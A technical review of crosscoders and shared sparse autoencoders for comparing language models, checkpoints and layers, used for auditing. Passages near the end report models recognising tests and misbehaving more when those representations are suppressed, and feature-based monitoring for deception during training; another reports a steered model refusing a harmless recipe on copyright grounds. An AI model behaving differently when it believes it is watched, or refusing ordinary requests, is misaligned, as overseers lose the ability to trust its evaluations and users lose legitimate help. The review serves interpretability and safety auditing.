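Oddly, even after the remedy, both models had almost the same number of exclusive features, often with similar meanings. The researchers reproduced this in a simulation by giving both models the same concepts but making some concepts active at different times in the two models. Pairs of similar exclusive features resemble the decoupled features that Minder and colleagues found in Gemma, and they aren't evidence that either model lacks a concept.

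Using one decoder vector for both models also assumes that a direction means the same thing in each. This is reasonable for a model and its fine-tuned version, but not for unrelated models.

### Features reserved for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken instead reserve features for each model and let shared features have two separate decoder vectors. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary into a shared part $S$, a part $A$ for one model and a part $B$ for the other. Training minimises

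$$\lVert X_A-F_{A\cup S}D_A\rVert^2+\lVert X_B-F_{B\cup S}D_B\rVert^2+\alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $F_{A\cup S}$ holds the activations of the features in $A$ and $S$, and $D_A$ holds their decoder vectors for model A. The auxiliary term $L_{\text{aux}}$ puts features that have stopped responding back to work. A feature in part $A$ receives no input from model B and contributes nothing to its reconstruction. As a single factorisation, this is

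$$[X_A,X_B]\approx[F_S,F_A,F_B]\begin{bmatrix}D_A^{S}&D_B^{S}\\D_A^{A}&0\\0&D_B^{B}\end{bmatrix}$$

These are the same two zero blocks as in SSICA, but in the decoder vectors instead of the time courses. Nobody seems to have pointed out the resemblance. SSICA treats the number of specific components as a maximum, whereas a DFC has a fixed number of exclusive features and an auxiliary term that discourages leaving any of them unused.

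A common concept can therefore end up in an exclusive feature. Suppose two models have 95 concepts in common and two each of their own, and a DFC has 90 shared features and five exclusive features for each model. The shared features leave out five of the common concepts. Each model's own concepts take up two of its exclusive features, and using the other three for common concepts lowers the reconstruction error. Three of each model's five exclusive features would then represent concepts that both models have.

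Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model or the other. They represented each concept as a random direction in 256 dimensions, then applied a random transformation to the second model's directions to imitate a different architecture. A feature counted as recovering a concept if the cosine similarity between the two exceeded 0.8. On average over five random seeds, the DFC recovered more exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, particularly when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. It also usually had more false positives, which were exclusive features that represented shared concepts or matched no concept.

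All the designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, though the delay was shorter for the DFC. This supports the view that ordinary crosscoders are biased toward shared features. The DFC also beat a crosscoder with designated shared features, but that comparison is less informative because Jiralerspong and Bricken kept the single decoder vector for both models, which can't fit concepts whose directions differ between the two.

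### Llama against Qwen

The main test on real models compared Llama 3.1 8B, from the American company Meta, with Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The DFC had about 6,550 exclusive features for each model, or 5% of its dictionary. It explained 81.7% of the variance, the same as a standard crosscoder, and its features were just as easy to label.

The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first had to pair up the models' activations. If one model reads "1989" as a single token and the other reads "198" and "9", their algorithm extends the shorter piece until both contain the same text. It then keeps each model's activation at the last token of its piece. The algorithm matched 99.2% of 1,000 text samples from start to finish. Most failures were in chat text, often with unusual quotation marks, symbols or emoji.

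To check the shared features, Jiralerspong and Bricken took directions that make Llama flattering, malicious or prone to invent facts, which they had found without the crosscoder. For each direction $v_A$, they selected the ten shared features with the most similar Llama decoder vectors and combined the corresponding Qwen vectors:

$$v_B=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,d_i^B}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\cos(d_i^A,v_A)$$

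Steering Qwen by adding $v_B$ to its activations had a similar effect to steering Llama with the original direction. Depending on the direction, Qwen became flattering, became manipulative or invented Nobel Prize winners. No single feature had a similarity above 0.38 with any of the three directions, so the translation depended on combining several features. The evidence consists only of sample answers, but they suggest that the shared features connect the two models. The test left out the exclusive features, so it provides no evidence about them.

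The researchers found a feature exclusive to Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Amplifying the feature produced something close to propaganda, and suppressing it produced a more truthful answer. A Llama feature similarly controlled claims of American superiority. Across 30 prompts for each feature, steering had a strong effect in the feature's own model and almost none in the other.

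Whether a feature appeared depended on the size of the exclusive parts and on the random seed:

| Subject of the feature | Standard crosscoder | DFC, 1% exclusive | DFC, 3% exclusive | DFC, 5% exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | Found | Found | Found | 3 of 3 seeds |
| American exceptionalism | Not found | Found | Found | 2 of 3 seeds |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending | Not found | Not found | Found | 2 of 3 seeds |
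| Hong Kong's status | Not found | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 seeds |
| Taiwan's status | Not found | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 seeds |
| Origins of COVID-19 | Not found | Not found | Not found | 1 of 3 seeds |

The standard crosscoder's version of the party feature ranked only 1,898th by relative decoder length, so an auditor working down the list might have stopped before reaching it. This gives the DFC a practical advantage. However, the matches in the table are loose. In one run the party feature responded to authoritarian governments in general, and in another to sensitive topics about China, so "found" means that a feature has a similar subject, but not necessarily the same direction.

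A second comparison was between OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek model also had a party-alignment feature, but DeepSeek built the model on Qwen3 8B, so this isn't an independent replication. The more interesting discovery was a difference the researchers hadn't known about, a GPT-OSS feature for refusing requests on copyright grounds. Amplifying this feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. With the feature suppressed, the model tried to reproduce copyrighted passages but mostly made them up.

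### Evidence that a feature is exclusive

In a standard crosscoder, a decoder vector near zero is at least weak evidence that a model lacks a feature, but in a DFC it is no evidence, because the design sets the vector to zero. An extra penalty on exclusive features can make exclusivity informative again. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) trained some of its 36 DFCs with this penalty, so that information should pass through shared features unless an exclusive one is needed.

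To get evidence from outside the crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a feature's decoder vector. They steered the first model with the original vector and the second with the translation, at ten strengths and on three open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?" A language model rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a feature that doesn't transfer scores 5.

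They sampled 500 features of each type and kept those that were active, easy to label and had a clear effect in their own model. The DFC's exclusive features scored 5 more often than the standard crosscoder's, many of which scored 1. If anything, the comparison favored the standard crosscoder, because it used that crosscoder's 500 most one-sided features for each model but a random sample of the DFC's. Shared features scored almost the same under both designs.

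However, a score of 5 can also mean that the translation failed. The paper's random sample of Llama features with that score includes hiking trails and severe winter weather, and the Qwen sample includes leap years and the web framework Django. Both models presumably represent all of these. The linear map minimises average error, so it is most accurate for common, strong directions and may translate a rare feature badly even if the other model has an equivalent.

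In one published example of a failure, a Llama feature made the model write about floating islands, while its translation made Qwen repeat "the user is the user". The rating was 1, which gives the feature a perfect exclusivity score, but incoherent text is poor evidence that Qwen has no representation of floating islands. Qwen falls into similar repetition about "the user" in three of the paper's five examples. The translation formula may contribute to this because it adds the map's fixed offset to every vector, which would shift all the translations in the same direction. A feature direction is a difference between activations, so the offset should cancel. Strong steering also often causes repetition, so the examples can't establish the cause.

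Jiralerspong and Bricken are careful to say that exclusivity concerns a representation and not a concept. Llama knows about the Chinese Communist Party, they point out, but has no direct linear equivalent of Qwen's feature. That claim is testable without steering. An auditor could train a linear classifier to predict from Llama's activations where Qwen's feature is active. If it succeeded on new text, Llama would have a linear equivalent of what the feature detects. This seems likely here, because the feature responds to text about dissent and human rights in China. The models could then differ only in what they do after recognising the subject, which would still matter to an auditor. (Latent Scaling can't make this check between unrelated models, because it looks for the same direction in both.)

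Separately trained dictionaries offer another check. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) trained a DFC on two vision models, DINO and CLIP, using small blocks of features in place of single ones. It then matched the blocks with those of a dictionary trained on each model alone:

| | DINO's own dictionary | CLIP's own dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks with a match in the DFC | 82% | 53% |
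| Matches among shared blocks | 26% | 62% |
| Matches among DINO-only blocks | 73% | 5% |
| Matches among CLIP-only blocks | 1% | 33% |

Most matches were ones the design allows. But 5% of them paired a block from CLIP's own dictionary with a DINO-only block, which casts doubt on whether those DINO-only blocks are exclusive to DINO. The paper leaves open whether recovery was low for CLIP because its visual features are a subset of DINO's or because they are harder to recover.

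A control without real differences would show how many exclusive features training produces on its own. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language changes, trains a null crosscoder as such a control and requires the real one to find at least twice as many specific features. Counting wouldn't work for a DFC because the analyst fixes the number of exclusive features in advance, but the auditor could compare how much variance those features explain in the real and control runs. A simple control would pair one model's activations with a randomly rotated copy of themselves. The two sets would contain the same concepts, so every exclusive feature would be a false positive.

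### The cost of checking false positives

Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that a safety audit should accept false positives, because overlooking a dangerous feature is worse than investigating a harmless one. They present the DFC as a screening tool whose results need to be checked with steering and behavioural tests. Whether accepting false positives is worthwhile depends on how many features the DFC flags and how well the checks work.

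The comparison of Llama and Qwen found 9,262 exclusive features that were active and easy to label. That was too many to read, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.1 select those whose descriptions suggested harmful content. It chose 251 from Qwen and 351 from Llama, most of which concerned violence, sexual content, hacking and other general safety topics. The researchers singled out nine features as meaningful differences between the models, but steering had a clear effect for only five of them. Reviewing all 602 candidates for 15 minutes each would take a person about 150 hours, or 30 hours for each of those five features. An AI system could do much of this work, though labelling the features had already required about half a million queries.

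Many of the candidates came in pairs, with both models having "exclusive" features for hacking instructions, sexually explicit text, medical misinformation and attempts to bypass safety rules. In tests, both models also refused such requests in similar ways. An auditor could remove many of these pairs with little effort by looking for features exclusive to one model that are active on the same text as features exclusive to the other.

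The filter is a bigger problem for the argument. It rejected more than 90% of the labelled features based on a short description, so it would discard a dangerous feature with a harmless-sounding label. Finding more exclusive concepts is useful only if they pass this filter. The exclusive parts also save work only if they contain a higher proportion of important features than the rest of the dictionary. Applying the same filter and steering tests to an equal number of shared features would measure this.

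Accepting false positives is still reasonable when they only lead to unnecessary tests, but the case for it is weaker if an auditor reports exclusivity itself as a finding. A statement that only Qwen represents hacking instructions would be false, and might lead someone to overlook the same risk in Llama.

### A mixture-of-experts model and a dense model

Some unrelated models differ in design as well as training. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many small subnetworks. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a five-layer model of each kind on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories, with both models using the same number of parameters per token.

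Their first crosscoder classed many features as shared even though each feature's decoder vectors for the two models were nearly perpendicular. They concluded that it overestimated what the models had in common. But the models were trained separately from scratch, so there is little reason for a common concept to have the same direction in both. One would expect nearly perpendicular vectors even if a feature represented exactly the same thing in each model. This doesn't explain the features with almost opposite vectors, which chance alone wouldn't produce in a space with many dimensions.

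The researchers then designated some features as shared. The penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 that had worked for related models gave poor reconstructions, and they needed a ratio of about 0.7. They attribute this to the greater difference between the models. A more specific reason may be that each shared feature must use a single decoder vector for both models, and a feature that can't fit both is of little use however low its penalty is.

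The final crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance. It had 910 features specific to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 18,940 shared by both. These counts depend heavily on the cutoffs, because the relative decoder lengths didn't form the three separate clusters usual for a base model and its fine-tuned version. Chaudhari and colleagues used the same score as Minder and colleagues, and counted a feature as dense-only above 0.7. At that score, the feature's decoder vector for the mixture-of-experts model is still 60% as long as its vector for the dense model. An overall difference in activation size between the two models would also shift the counts unless the analyst removed it first.

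They interpret the smaller number of features found only in the mixture-of-experts model as a sign of more specialised representations. Yet these features were active more often than shared ones, and dense-only features less often. Frequent activity may instead mean that a feature covers several concepts, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found. Comparing two dense models trained from different seeds would show how many features appear in only one model even when both have the same design.

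### Dictionaries for three or more models

A universal SAE extends the shared dictionary to several models without reserving any of it. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 6,144 features on three vision models called DinoV2, SigLIP and ViT. At each step, they chose one model $i$ at random, encoded its activations, and used the result to reconstruct all three:

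$$\sum_{j=1}^{3}\lVert X_j-\Psi_i(X_i)\,D_j\rVert$$

Here $\Psi_i$ is model $i$'s encoder. Unlike a crosscoder, a universal SAE can compute the feature activations from any single model, so we can see which models use a feature.

For each feature, Thasarathan and colleagues calculated the share $p_i$ of its activity that came from model $i$, and from these shares the entropy

$$-\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}p_i\log p_i$$

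This measure is 1 if all three models use the feature equally often, 0.63 if two use it equally and the third never does, and 0 if only one uses it. The values peaked at 1 and around 0.6, and few were below 0.2. The features with low values included some active only in DinoV2, which responded to converging lines, tilted views and other cues of perspective. Training works against such features, because anything active in one model also has to help reconstruct the others. Finding them is better evidence that a feature is specific to one model than finding a feature in a part of the dictionary reserved for that model.

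Thasarathan and colleagues also compared the shared dictionary with separately trained SAEs and found that only 23% to 38% of its features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5. They infer that universal training discovers concepts that separate training may miss. But Paulo and Belrose found that two ordinary SAEs trained from different seeds also differ in many of their features, so a difference in seeds could explain the low overlap.

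The choice of method can change how much the models seem to share. Ognev and colleagues trained several kinds of shared dictionary on the same four language models. With one kind, SharedSAE, all four models used most features almost equally. With the others, most features were heavily one-sided for at least one pair of models. A standard crosscoder explained only 23% of the variance in one of the models, Gemma 3, while SharedSAE explained 82%. SharedSAE does better partly because it rescales each model's scores before choosing the active features, so a model with large activations can't dominate the choice.

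*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) also found that models shared many features, after translating four models' activations into a common space. An SAE trained in that space selected 32 features per token, and any two models had about 24 of them in common. The overlap was just as high for a fifth model that was not used to train the SAE.

Ognev and colleagues tested new models more thoroughly by training a dictionary on three of their four models, freezing it, and then training only an encoder and decoder for the fourth. Whichever model they left out, the result explained 97% to 98% as much variance as an SAE made for that model alone. Models from different families therefore seem to share most of their variance. They could still differ in important ways, because a feature for one political subject accounts for very little variance. An auditor who attaches a new model this way can reuse the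 existing labels, but anything peculiar to that model will either remain unexplained or appear under a label written for something else.

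## Shared dictionaries across training checkpoints and layers

The checkpoints that a developer saves during training have an order, and so do the layers of a model, unlike the people in an fMRI study or language models from different developers. Because of this order, a shared dictionary can show when a feature appears, how long it lasts and whether its direction changes, as well as which models have it.

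The order of checkpoints and layers also helps identify artefacts. If a feature is strong at the first and third checkpoints but missing at the second, the gap may well be an artefact. But neighbouring checkpoints and layers are not independent. Each checkpoint starts from the previous one's weights, and each layer computes its activations from the previous layer's, so finding a feature in ten checkpoints or ten layers is weaker evidence than finding a brain network in ten people.

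### Features that appear during training

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on a middle layer of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used 32 of the 154 public checkpoints, including all 20 from the first 10,000 of 143,000 training steps. Each feature had a separate decoder vector for each checkpoint, and they used the vector's length as a measure of the feature's strength at that checkpoint.

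Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the untrained model, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then gradually faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later times. Most of this second group lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. These step numbers are approximate because the checkpoints are unevenly spaced. Pythia has none between steps 512 and 1,000, and the last eight that Ge and colleagues used are almost 14,000 steps apart.

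Around step 1,000, most features also rotated so sharply that their decoder vectors before and after were nearly perpendicular. They rotated more slowly after that. A single SAE has fixed decoder vectors, so most of these features would have seemed to vanish around that step.

More complex features tended to peak later. A language model rated the complexity of 100 features, and the ratings correlated with peak time at 0.31, so they accounted for about 10% of the variation in peak time. In the larger Pythia model, features that respond to the previous token formed between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

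The length of a decoder vector doesn't show whether the model uses the feature, so Ge and colleagues estimated each feature's effect on several tasks. They multiplied the feature's activation by the rate at which the task score changes with that activation. One task was to choose the right verb after "The teachers near the desk". Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark phrases like "near the desk".

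Removing a few dozen of the most important features disrupted performance, and keeping only those features usually restored it. It didn't on a harder task, in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", so the top features account for only part of the computation there.

### Relative indirect effect

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used effects of this kind to measure how a feature's importance changes. They trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. Their tasks also tested whether verbs agree with their subjects. For the beginning of a sentence $x$, with one correct and one wrong continuation, they define

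$$m(x)=\log p(\text{wrong}\mid x)-\log p(\text{correct}\mid x)$$

The indirect effect of feature $i$ at checkpoint $c$ is the increase in $m$ after setting the feature's activation to zero:

$$\text{IE}_i^c=m(x\mid f_i=0)-m(x)$$

A positive value means that the feature helps the model choose correctly. Bayazit and colleagues approximate this effect from gradients and average it over many sentences. For three checkpoints, the relative indirect effect is

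$$\text{RelIE}_i=\frac{\big(|\text{IE}_i^{1}|,\;|\text{IE}_i^{2}|,\;|\text{IE}_i^{3}|\big)}{|\text{IE}_i^{1}|+|\text{IE}_i^{2}|+|\text{IE}_i^{3}|}$$

A feature with the values (0, 0, 1) matters only at the last checkpoint, so it emerged late. The values (1, 0, 0) describe a feature that vanishes after the first checkpoint, and three equal values describe one that persists.

The three Pythia checkpoints came after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens. A feature for the word ending "-ans" became less important over training, with scores of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 at the three checkpoints. A feature for plural nouns that refer to people scored 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30, and one for prepositions scored 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. Accuracy had levelled off by 4 billion tokens, so a benchmark alone would not have shown the later changes.

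BLOOM's early features often worked in only one language. By the last checkpoint, the languages shared more of their ten most important features, although Hindi and Arabic shared fewer with the rest.

A few features seemed to disappear and return. One that responds to "man" scored 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 across the three checkpoints. The model may have stopped using this feature and started again, or the crosscoder may have assigned the concept to a different feature at the middle checkpoint. Features with this pattern were generally harder to interpret.

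To test the measure, Bayazit and colleagues removed the ten most important features one at a time and compared the damage at two checkpoints. Relative indirect effect correlated with the ratio of the damage at about 0.95 in both Pythia and OLMo. Relative decoder length correlated at 0.79 and 0.84, and at only 0.32 for one task in the earliest Pythia comparison. Decoder length is therefore an unreliable measure of a feature's importance for a task. The test is weaker evidence that relative indirect effect is correct, because that measure uses gradients to approximate the same removal that the test performs.

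The formula also discards the sign of the effect, so a feature that harms performance by 0.4 at one checkpoint and improves it by 0.4 at the next looks as if its role hasn't changed.

Another problem is that the crosscoder computes each feature's activation from all the checkpoints together. Even an untrained model has a distinctive activation for "woman", simply because it is a different word from the others. If a later checkpoint develops a real feature for "woman", the crosscoder may also give that feature a decoder vector in the early model, which would make the feature appear to emerge earlier than it did.

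### Could shrinkage delay a feature's apparent start?

The sparsity penalty can cause the opposite error. An L1 penalty can reduce a weak concept's decoder vector to zero in one model while leaving a stronger version in the other, as happened in the Gemma crosscoder. Across checkpoints, this would make a feature seem to appear later than it did.

Suppose the penalty shortens every decoder vector by 0.4. One concept grows steadily from a strength of 0 at step 1,000 to 1.0 at step 11,000, so its decoder vector stays at zero until step 5,000. A second concept also grows steadily from step 1,000 but reaches only 0.5 by step 11,000, so its vector stays at zero until step 9,000. The second feature would seem to start 4,000 steps after the first, even though both began together. Subtracting a constant doesn't move a peak, so Ge and colleagues' finding about complexity and peak times is more reliable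 than the steps at which features first appear.

Bayazit and colleagues used the L1 penalty. Relative indirect effect doesn't avoid the problem, because a feature affects the model through its decoder vector, so a zero vector gives a zero effect. They also set average effects below 0.1 to zero. If a feature's average effects at two checkpoints are 0.09 and 0.5, the second checkpoint's share of the total should be 0.85, but this cutoff makes it 1.

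Ge and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with one based on tanh, which rises almost linearly at first and then levels off. In the shrinkage example from the Gemma comparison, where the true strengths were 1.0 and 0.3, L1 left lengths of 0.6 and 0. A tanh penalty with the same weight would leave about 0.77 and 0. It shrinks the strong feature less but still removes the weak one, and features are usually weak when they first appear. Their crosscoder also leaves inactive features with short decoder vectors instead of zero vectors, which makes it harder to tell a weak feature from an absent one.

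Neither paper tests directly for this delay. Ge and colleagues come closest by checking whether decoder length reflects a feature's strength. For each checkpoint, they trained linear classifiers to predict from the model's activations where each feature was active. The classifiers' errors correlated with decoder length at −0.87 on average, so features with longer decoder vectors tended to be easier to detect.

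That correlation would remain high even with severe shrinkage. If a feature's true strength rises evenly from 0 to 1 and the penalty subtracts 0.4, the decoder vector's length is zero for the first 40% of the rise but still correlates with true strength at 0.94. A better test would use only the checkpoints where the decoder vector is close to zero. If a classifier could still find the feature there, and did so better than a classifier trained on the untrained model, the feature would have emerged earlier than the crosscoder indicated.

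Latent Scaling, the test for shrinkage in the Gemma crosscoder, wouldn't work well here because it tests for a single direction, and most features change direction around step 1,000. An analyst would have to estimate a new decoder vector for each checkpoint, as in the second stage of dual regression, then compare its length with the length obtained from shuffled tokens.

Dates can also be wrong when the crosscoder splits one concept into several features, each covering a different period. Ge and colleagues found three features for long passages of repeated text. These features appeared and disappeared abruptly and never overlapped, and almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 had one of them. Dating the concept by the last feature would place its origin much too late.

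As with latent decoupling in the Gemma crosscoder, the penalty does nothing to prevent the splitting, which only takes up an extra place in the dictionary. This fits the finding that larger dictionaries divided the concept among more features. Ge and colleagues describe such cases as rare and mostly limited to features that are active very often.

### One dictionary for all layers

Researchers have used both kinds of sharing described at the start of this report to build dictionaries for the layers of a single model. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model, giving each feature one activation per token and a separate decoder vector for every layer. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on all layers, treating each layer's activations as separate training examples. Each feature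 in this SAE has one decoder vector for all layers and a separate activation at each layer.

Lindsey and colleagues compared their crosscoder with 18 separate SAEs. The crosscoder described the whole model far more compactly, because one feature could represent a concept that persisted across several layers, while the separate SAEs had to represent it again at each layer. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder therefore had a much lower loss. However, it needed about twice as much computation to reach a given loss when the training budget was large.

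Most features were strongest at one layer and faded on either side, often gradually. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a gradual rise doesn't prove that several layers build a feature together, because one layer might produce it and the next amplify it.

Lawson and colleagues found that a feature was usually active at only one layer on any single token. That layer varied from token to token, and over 10 million tokens most features were active at many layers. The team had expected features to switch on at some layer and stay active through later ones.

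To measure this, they treated a feature's activations across the layers as a probability distribution. If $L$ is the layer, $J$ the feature and $T$ the token, the measure is

$$\frac{E[\text{Var}(L\mid J,T)]}{E[\text{Var}(L\mid J)]}$$

The ratio divides a feature's spread over layers on a single token by its spread over all tokens. Suppose a feature is active only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another. It has no spread on either token, so the ratio is 0. If it were equally active at both layers on both tokens, the ratio would be 1. For the Pythia models, the ratio was roughly 0.01 to 0.1.

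Rotation may explain part of this result. If a concept persists but its direction drifts, the SAE needs a different feature for each direction, and each one is active only briefly. Limiting the SAE to 32 active features per layer may also have cut off weaker activations.

Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for rotation with existing linear maps that bring each layer's representation closer to the last layer's. Features then spread over somewhat more layers on single tokens, but the overall pattern remained. Rotation could still explain the pattern, because the maps were designed to predict the model's output, not to align features.

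The two designs can give different accounts of the same model, as their equations imply:

| What happens in the model | Cross-layer crosscoder | Multi-layer SAE |
|---|---|---|
| A concept persists while its direction rotates | One feature with a rotating decoder vector | Several features, each active at a few layers |
| A concept keeps its direction but starts at different layers on different tokens | One feature whose decoder vectors average over the tokens | One feature that starts at a different layer on each token |

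The second row suggests another explanation for the gradual rises in the crosscoder. Suppose a concept appears suddenly at layer 3 on half the tokens and at layer 9 on the rest, and then stays at full strength. If the crosscoder represents the concept with one feature, that feature would have half its full length from layers 3 to 8. The concept would then seem to grow in stages, even though it appears all at once on each token.

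Lawson and colleagues started with a design like the crosscoder but abandoned it because a single activation can't show how a feature's activity changes from layer to layer. They also doubted that one set of features should describe both the early layers, which mostly represent the current word, and the later ones, which represent more of the context.

The multi-layer SAE reconstructed some models much better than others. With 32 active features, it left about 8% to 11% of the variance unexplained in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, 21% in Gemma 2 2B and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B.

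### Features passed from one layer to the next

Layers differ from subjects because a transformer, the standard design for language models, adds each layer's output to what it received. If $x_\ell$ is the activation vector after layer $\ell$, then

$$x_{\ell+1}=x_\ell+g_\ell(x_\ell)$$

where $g_\ell$ is the new layer's contribution. Anything in $x_\ell$ therefore remains in $x_{\ell+1}$ unless the new layer cancels it. A concept that layer 2 computes can appear in every later layer even if none of them computes it again.

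This undermines the usual reason for trusting a component that many individuals share. CanICA relies on noise being independent between people's scans, and gives a pattern shared by nine people a singular value of 3, the square root of 9. Suppose an artefact arises at layer 2 of an 18-layer model and passes unchanged to the end. It appears in 17 layers, so its singular value would be about 4.1. The artefact would look better established than the pattern found in all nine people, though it arose only once.

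A researcher could test whether a later layer computes a feature itself by removing the feature's direction after an earlier layer and checking whether the feature returns. If it doesn't, the later layers were probably only passing it on. If it does, either a later layer computes it again or the information survived elsewhere in the activations.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the activations just before one processing block and on what that block adds. Its encoder could read only the earlier activations. The features formed three clear groups: those only in the input, those only in the block's output, and those in both. Features found only in the output were often more general than the features that fed into them. One responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", while each of its strongest input features responded to one particular word of this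 kind.

Features found in both places tended to have only slightly similar directions in the two, and the similarity varied a lot. The block apparently repeats many features along a new direction. Persistence across layers can therefore involve more than passive copying, even when no layer adds a new concept.

Checkpoints depend on each other through their weights, which carry over from one checkpoint to the next. Activations don't carry over, because each checkpoint processes the text from the beginning. A feature found in 20 checkpoints of one training run may reflect a single accident early in that run. Independent evidence has to come from other runs, much as repeated scans of one person can't replace scans of other people. Ge and colleagues' result about step 1,000 is therefore based on two training runs, however many checkpoints and features they examined.

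### Following evaluation awareness through training

For its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic compared checkpoints using one SAE instead of a crosscoder. The researchers trained the SAE on the middle layer of a single checkpoint from post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. They confirmed that its reconstruction error and sparsity were similar on other checkpoints, then ranked features by how much their average activation changed between an early checkpoint and the final model.

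Several related features, including the one for fake or suspicious content, were among the ten that grew most on tests of misbehaviour. The system card also reports that the model increasingly wrote that it was being tested, which could have activated such features. For one set of tests, however, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, before the model had written anything, so the growth there must come from how the model processes the prompt. Those prompts closely resembled scenarios used in training, so the model may simply have learned to recognise that type of scenario, but related features also grew on other tests.

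The features hardly changed on ordinary documents, so a general drift in the SAE's readings is unlikely. The largest changes on everyday chat questions were in features for the format of conversations. Comparing two checkpoints with little relevant training between them would show how large the top changes are by chance.

Using a single SAE limits what the comparison could find. A concept that first arose after the checkpoint used to train the SAE would probably have no feature of its own, and a concept whose direction rotated would seem to weaken. Stable reconstruction error makes large, widespread rotations unlikely, but it wouldn't reveal the rotation of a rare feature. Anthropic found no features for deception or secrecy among those that changed, but says this doesn't settle whether the model had learned to deceive.

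Each suppression experiment targeted one of 14 directions related to recognising tests. The unaltered model misbehaved on none of 100 artificial scenarios. Suppressing some directions raised the misbehaviour rate to as much as 8% or 9%, while suppressing ten random features had no such effect. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved about 11% of the time without any suppression. In a test involving financial crimes, misbehaviour stayed at zero throughout.

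An earlier checkpoint was more sensitive to suppression, and in some cases it misbehaved more than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic infers that training also improved the model in ways unrelated to recognising tests. It thinks the ability to recognise tests may have existed near the start of post-training and become more prominent later. If so, the SAE recorded an existing feature growing stronger rather than a new one appearing.

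Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) has sections on comparing models' internals and on suppressing representations of evaluation awareness. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on behaviour have so far been modest.

The company also used SAE features to monitor Claude Mythos Preview during training. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of that model's system card, an automated system regularly sampled transcripts from post-training and tracked features for concepts such as deception, distress and evaluation awareness. This can give an early warning, but only for concepts already chosen for tracking. The transcripts also change as the model learns, so a feature may become more active because the model is writing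 different text. Running every checkpoint on the same fixed set of transcripts would distinguish this from a change in how the model processes the same text.
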